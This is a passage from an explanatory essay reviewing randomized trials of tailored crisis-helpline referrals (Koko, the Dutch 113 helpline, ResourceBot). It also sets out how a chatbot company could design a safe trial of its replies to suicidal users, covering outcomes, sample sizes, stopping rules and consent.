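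The most important evidence is still missing, because neither *DistressBench* nor Bentley and colleagues can show that people are safer with a chatbot that scores higher. A high score might mean that more users contact someone who can help, or only that the chatbot writes responses that clinicians like.

Researchers could score real conversations, with users' permission, and check whether the scores correlate with what those users say a week later that they did. But any correlation would be hard to interpret, like those from therapy sessions, because chatbots probably reply worst in the most difficult conversations. To test whether the reply itself made a difference, researchers would have to assign replies to people at random.

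## Randomized trials of crisis referrals

Researchers have randomized the part of a reply that follows a helpline number, comparing a standard referral with one tailored to the person's own reason for not wanting to call. In the trials described here, staff wrote the tailored text in advance and software selected it, so none of the trials tested replies written by a language model.

### The Koko trial

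Koko was an app where people posted about stressful situations and anonymous peers replied. Software and human moderators looked for posts suggesting that someone might be in serious, imminent danger. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app, then studied the 1,580 whose posts the system flagged.

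Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services for their country and type of problem. The control group then carried on using the app. In the other group, a bot asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" People who answered "very likely" also carried on using the app. The rest saw a menu of common reasons for avoiding crisis services and could tap one to read a few sentences about it. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for example, learned that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

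The bot later asked participants whether they had tried any of the services. In the tailored group, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is a relative increase of 23%, or one more person saying yes for every 11 who received the tailored version.

Only 41% of the flagged users answered this question. If none of the others used a service, the figures drop to 20.5% and 16.1%. The answers are also hard to interpret, because 41% of the people who had told the bot they weren't in a crisis reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them were hiding a crisis. Others may have counted opening a link as trying a service. Morris co-founded Koko, which was a for-profit company at the time.

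The trial also can't separate the effect of the tailored information from the effect of the question that came before it. The bot asked only the tailored group how likely they were to use the services, and answering may itself have prompted some people to act. Within the tailored group, people who read about more barriers weren't more likely to report using a service.

Prewritten text can become outdated, as the reassurance about the police shows. In the later US data that Drapeau analyzed, centers sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls, so a company that reused the old sentence would now give some users a figure that is too low.

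*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports another trial on Koko, with 374 young people. Some received a hotline number, and others did a one-minute exercise, listing ways of coping and people to contact. Those who did the exercise were more than twice as likely to report using the resources they received. But their resources included the plan they had just made, which is much easier to use than a hotline.

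### The Dutch helpline trial

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. About 70% score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested whether tailored text would persuade more of them to do so.

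The trial enrolled 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts and excluded anyone who already felt very likely to contact the helpline. All participants were asked to choose a reason they might not want to talk to a counselor. The control group then read general advice. The tailored group read advice about the reason they had chosen, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could click either "exit" or "helpline."

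Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the control group clicked through to the helpline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 4, so tailoring probably didn't produce a benefit as large as Koko's. The tailored group rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, at 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55 for the control group. Both groups had started at about 2.4.

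More people left early in the tailored group (39.5%) than in the control group (34.2%). The difference was just short of statistically significant, but the tailored page may have been too much to read for some people in distress. If none of those who left used the link, the rates of link use would be 20.0% with tailoring and 23.5% without.

### Why the two trials disagree

| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
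|---|---|---|
| Participants | App users whose posts suggested a crisis | People with severe suicidal thoughts who didn't feel very likely to call |
| Control group | List of crisis services | Question about barriers, then general advice |
| Tailored group | List, question about likelihood of use, then information on barriers | Question about barriers, then advice on the chosen one |
| Outcome | Said they had tried a service, typically 11 hours later | Clicked the helpline link immediately |
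| Lost before the end | 58.7% | 36.8% |
| Result, tailored and control | 48.9% and 39.8% | 33.1% and 35.7% |

If tailoring had the same effect in both trials, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Some difference between the trials therefore probably changed the effect of tailoring.

The control groups most likely explain why the Koko trial found a benefit and the Dutch trial didn't. Both groups in the Dutch trial had to think about what was stopping them, but only the tailored group did in the Koko trial, and that reflection may be what produced the benefit. The Dutch trial is therefore the better test of tailored wording, while the Koko trial tested whether a short exchange does better than a list.

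The Dutch control group also clicked through far more often than the website's usual visitors, even though the trial had excluded the people most eager to call. People who volunteer for a study may be more cooperative, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, a question followed by two clear buttons may achieve more than carefully matched advice.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone who takes a test at night might call the next morning, and Koko's follow-up could capture that call, while a count of immediate clicks would miss it. The rise in stated likelihood fits this explanation, but such statements are weak evidence. In the Koko trial, 31% of those who had felt "very likely" to use a service reported not using one, and 43% of those who had felt "not likely" reported using one.

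It is less clear that differences between the study populations explain the results. The Dutch trial excluded people who were ready to call, and Koko also gave its information only to reluctant users. If the information caused the whole 9-point rise, its effect on those users must have been nearly 12 points.

The reasons people gave may matter more. In the Dutch trial, the most common was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko's researchers knew that some users thought they weren't in danger, but deliberately left this reason off the menu because the bot couldn't tell whether a user was wrong, and contradicting them might have felt dismissive. This let Koko focus on barriers that a few facts can remove, but a chatbot could ask users more about the other barriers.

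### ResourceBot

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Koko approach for repeated use. For two weeks, 74 US adults with recent suicidal thoughts received six short surveys a day on their phones. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, the software launched ResourceBot, at most once a day.

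ResourceBot runs entirely on if-then rules. It checks that the person is in distress, offers services to call or text, asks what might stop them from using those services, and shows a prewritten reply to the reason they pick. Someone who picks "I can handle it on my own" sees two slides about that reason. Like Woebot's scripts, these replies are both individualized and guideline-driven.

The software launched ResourceBot 221 times for 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time. In the follow-up surveys an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. The most common reasons they gave were that it wouldn't help (46% of surveys) and that they had handled things alone (42%).

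The study had no control group and only 35 people, so it doesn't show that ResourceBot is useless. Even if all 35 answered a follow-up, zero uses would be compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. An hour is also a short time to decide whether to call.

But a third of these participants had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. A slide correcting misconceptions is unlikely to help someone whose last call went badly. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest offering a wider range of help, such as coping skills. A generative chatbot could also ask what went wrong on the earlier call, but none of these trials tested that.

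### Which part of the reply to randomize

None of these trials measured whether people were safer afterwards. In their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research that follows people up to see how chatbots' replies affect them. A company with a live chatbot could run such a study by randomizing one part of the reply and keeping the rest the same.

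What happens after the helpline number is a good part to choose. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found support for showing standard resources, but what should follow is much less certain. Four groups would separate the effects that the earlier trials mixed together:

| Group | Asks what might stop the person getting help | What the chatbot writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | General encouragement |
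| Question only | Yes | The same general encouragement |
| Matched text | Yes | Approved text for the reason given |
| Model's own reply | Yes | A reply composed for this person |

Comparing "question only" with "standard" would measure the effect of asking. Comparing "matched text" with "question only" would repeat the Dutch test, and the remaining group would show whether a generative model improves on approved text. A later trial could randomize what happens when someone refuses the referral, the situation that *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* examines.

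Every group needs the same minimum care. The chatbot should acknowledge what the person has written, ask directly about suicide, give a local crisis line with a text option, and withhold dangerous information. It should do all of this before the randomized part, so that the experiment never delays someone who is ready to call. Koko's researchers applied the same principle by letting users who answered "very likely" skip the extra information. Anyone who describes an attempt in progress should leave the experiment and get the company's full emergency response.

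### Outcomes and their weaknesses

The main outcome should be later self-harm, because referrals are meant to prevent it. Preventing it matters to users too. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 66% of people who had suicidal thoughts in the past year rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as very or extremely important. Across the whole sample, no other goal had a larger gap between its importance and how often AI helped with it.

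| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm within three months | Medical records and a survey | Records miss people who don't seek care |
| Contact with a person | Survey, or helpline data if the user agrees | The contact may be brief or unwelcome |
| Leaving the chat | App logs | The person may have called someone or given up |
| Distress the next day | Short questionnaire | People who feel worst may not answer |

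Medical records could make a good reply look harmful. If a tailored reply persuades more people to see a doctor after hurting themselves, recorded self-harm will rise even if actual self-harm doesn't. A survey would help detect this.

Leaving the chat is especially ambiguous. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the AI, including the one frustrated by repeated advice to call a helpline. Sleep may have been what some of these people needed, but researchers can't tell from an app log whether someone left calm or angry.

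A company that optimized only for quick measures might make people less safe without noticing. A reply could increase clicks by frightening people, or reduce distress for a night by helping them avoid everyone they know. Relying on quick measures alone is tempting because clicks can be recorded within seconds and benchmark scores don't require any users.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends mainly on how common the outcome is. Let *p₁* be the share with the outcome in one group and *p₂* the share in the other. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is roughly

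√{[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / *n*}.

A trial with 80% power will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. At a two-sided significance level of 5%, this requires the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

A trial needs about 10,800 people per group to detect a fall in self-harm from 2% to 1.5%. In the sample-size calculation, the variances of the two groups add up to 0.0196 + 0.0148 = 0.0344, and the squared difference between the two rates is 0.000025.

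| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Use of a crisis service: 39% or 49% | 380 |
| Suicide attempts: 22% or 16.5% | 800 |
| Self-harm: 2% or 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Self-harm: 2% or 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Self-harm: 0.1% or 0.08% | 353,000 |

The first row uses the rates that Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) took from Koko to plan the Dutch trial, in their protocol for *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. They calculated a total of 775, close to the 760 here. The second row uses 22% because that share of patients in *Prediction of suicide attempts* attempted suicide within six months. The rate among all chatbot users will be far lower, so a trial that enrolled only people at high risk could be much smaller.

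A trial designed to find harm should plan for the fourth row. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes more people than detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, because the outcome varies more when it is more common. Four groups with three planned comparisons also need more people than two groups, since each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive.

False flags increase the required sample size further. Suppose only 12% of flagged users are in danger, as with the weaker classifier described earlier, and the others never harm themselves. Rates of 2% and 1.5% among those in danger become 0.24% and 0.18% among everyone enrolled, and the trial needs about 91,000 people per group. The company could avoid most of this increase by asking about suicide first and randomizing only people who say yes, but it would learn nothing about those who hide their suicidal thoughts.

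### Why deaths can't be the main outcome

Deaths are too rare to be a practical outcome measure for these trials. If one person in 10,000 died by suicide during the follow-up, a trial would need about 3.5 million people per group to detect a 20% reduction. In a trial with 10,800 per group, researchers would expect about one death in each. Two deaths in one group and none in the other would be almost no evidence about which reply was safer.

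Deaths are also slow to appear in official records, and an anonymous app can't match its users to those records. Above all, nobody should keep a trial running until enough people have died to settle the question. Researchers should still investigate every death they learn of, because they may find a dangerous reply in a single transcript that they would miss in the averages.

### Follow-up

Missing answers could easily hide the result. With 10,800 people per group, self-harm rates of 2% and 1.5% mean that 216 people in the first group and 162 in the second harm themselves, a difference of 54. If 40% of the second group never answer, 54 unrecorded cases among those 4,320 people would erase the apparent benefit. The Koko trial lost more than 40% of its participants within a day.

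The trial protocol *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes how researchers used health records to find outpatients at increased risk and assigned them to usual care alone or to an offer of one of two prevention programs. They looked for suicide attempts in medical, insurance and death records, so they could include people who ignored the offer. Follow-up lasted 18 months, according to The Mental Elf, a site that summarizes mental health research.

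A chatbot company would need users' permission to do the same, and some would refuse. For users who agree, it could combine records with short surveys sent the next day, after a week and after three months. It should contact every group equally often, because a friendly message asking how someone is doing may be a form of support.

### When to stop

An independent board should check the results while the trial is running, but repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If the board checks five times and stops whenever a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, it will stop about 14% of trials in which the replies are equally safe. Researchers normally correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks.

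The board can reasonably accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. Suppose that halfway through the trial, 140 people have harmed themselves after the tailored reply and 108 after the standard one. Chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. That may be enough to stop using the tailored reply, but an equally large gap in its favor would be a reason to continue until the evidence is stronger. If a reply encourages suicide, its group should be paused immediately, whatever the totals are.

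These rules work only if results arrive before enrollment ends. An estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of risk, so OpenAI could enroll 21,600 of them in a few hours. Everyone would have received the experimental reply before anyone knew its effects. The company should start with a few hundred people, wait for their results and then expand.

### Consent

Koko's users had agreed to research when they accepted its terms and conditions. The later trial by Cohen and colleagues relied on similar terms, and some bioethicists condemned it for experimenting without proper consent on people who might be suicidal. Morris defended the approach, arguing that a consent form at that moment would drive people away from help.

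Hardly anyone reads terms of service, but someone in a crisis shouldn't have to study a consent form before getting a phone number. The Dutch helpline asked for explicit consent and let people take its test without joining the trial. This was fairer to participants, though the results apply only to people willing to take part.

The outreach trial randomly assigned patients before asking for their consent, then offered some of them a program. This modified Zelen design is easier to defend when everyone keeps their usual care and can decline the extra program. It is harder to defend in a chatbot trial, because users see the experimental reply before they can decline it.

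A chatbot company could instead ask adults for consent when they are well. A short notice could explain that if they seem distressed, they will always get crisis information, but the rest of the reply may vary and researchers may contact them afterwards. People could opt in, choose whether to share health records, and withdraw at any time. Those who opt in will differ from those who don't, but comparing the randomly assigned groups would still be fair.

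### Assigning support and letting people choose it

A trial assigns a kind of support to people who might never have chosen it, which can change how they experience it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of preference, and analyzed ratings from 944 people.

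People who chose the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation about a point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who chose the AI but got a human. People who wanted a human but got the AI rated its empathy no higher than other participants rated the humans' empathy. But a language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen the AI, so the same reply can apparently feel better to someone who wanted to talk to an AI.

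Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked with ChatGPT. All 981 people in the analysis used it for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name more than one option.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
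|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of assigned personal conversations therefore seems to have made people more willing to confide in AI and less inclined to choose a human. This trial didn't test choice against assignment, because everyone had to use ChatGPT. It also measured people's stated preferences rather than whom they later talked to. The analysis left out more than half of the 2,539 people enrolled, many of them because they used the chatbot too little. The shift is still a good reason for a crisis trial to ask about contact with friends and family after a month as well as the next day, because a chatbot that responds warmly to someone's reasons for not calling might help them call that night but also make them more likely to turn to it next time.

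Researchers should also record what people want before assigning them to groups. Varadarajan and colleagues found that about 22% of people ranked an immediate handoff first and 25% ranked it last. Suppose that assigning everyone to a handoff raises the share who talk to someone by 20 percentage points among those who like the idea most, lowers it by 10 points among those who like it least, and changes nothing for the rest. The overall share would rise by 1.9 points. A button that let people choose the handoff could raise it by 4.4 points if only the people who like the idea most used it, so the trial should include a group that gets the button.
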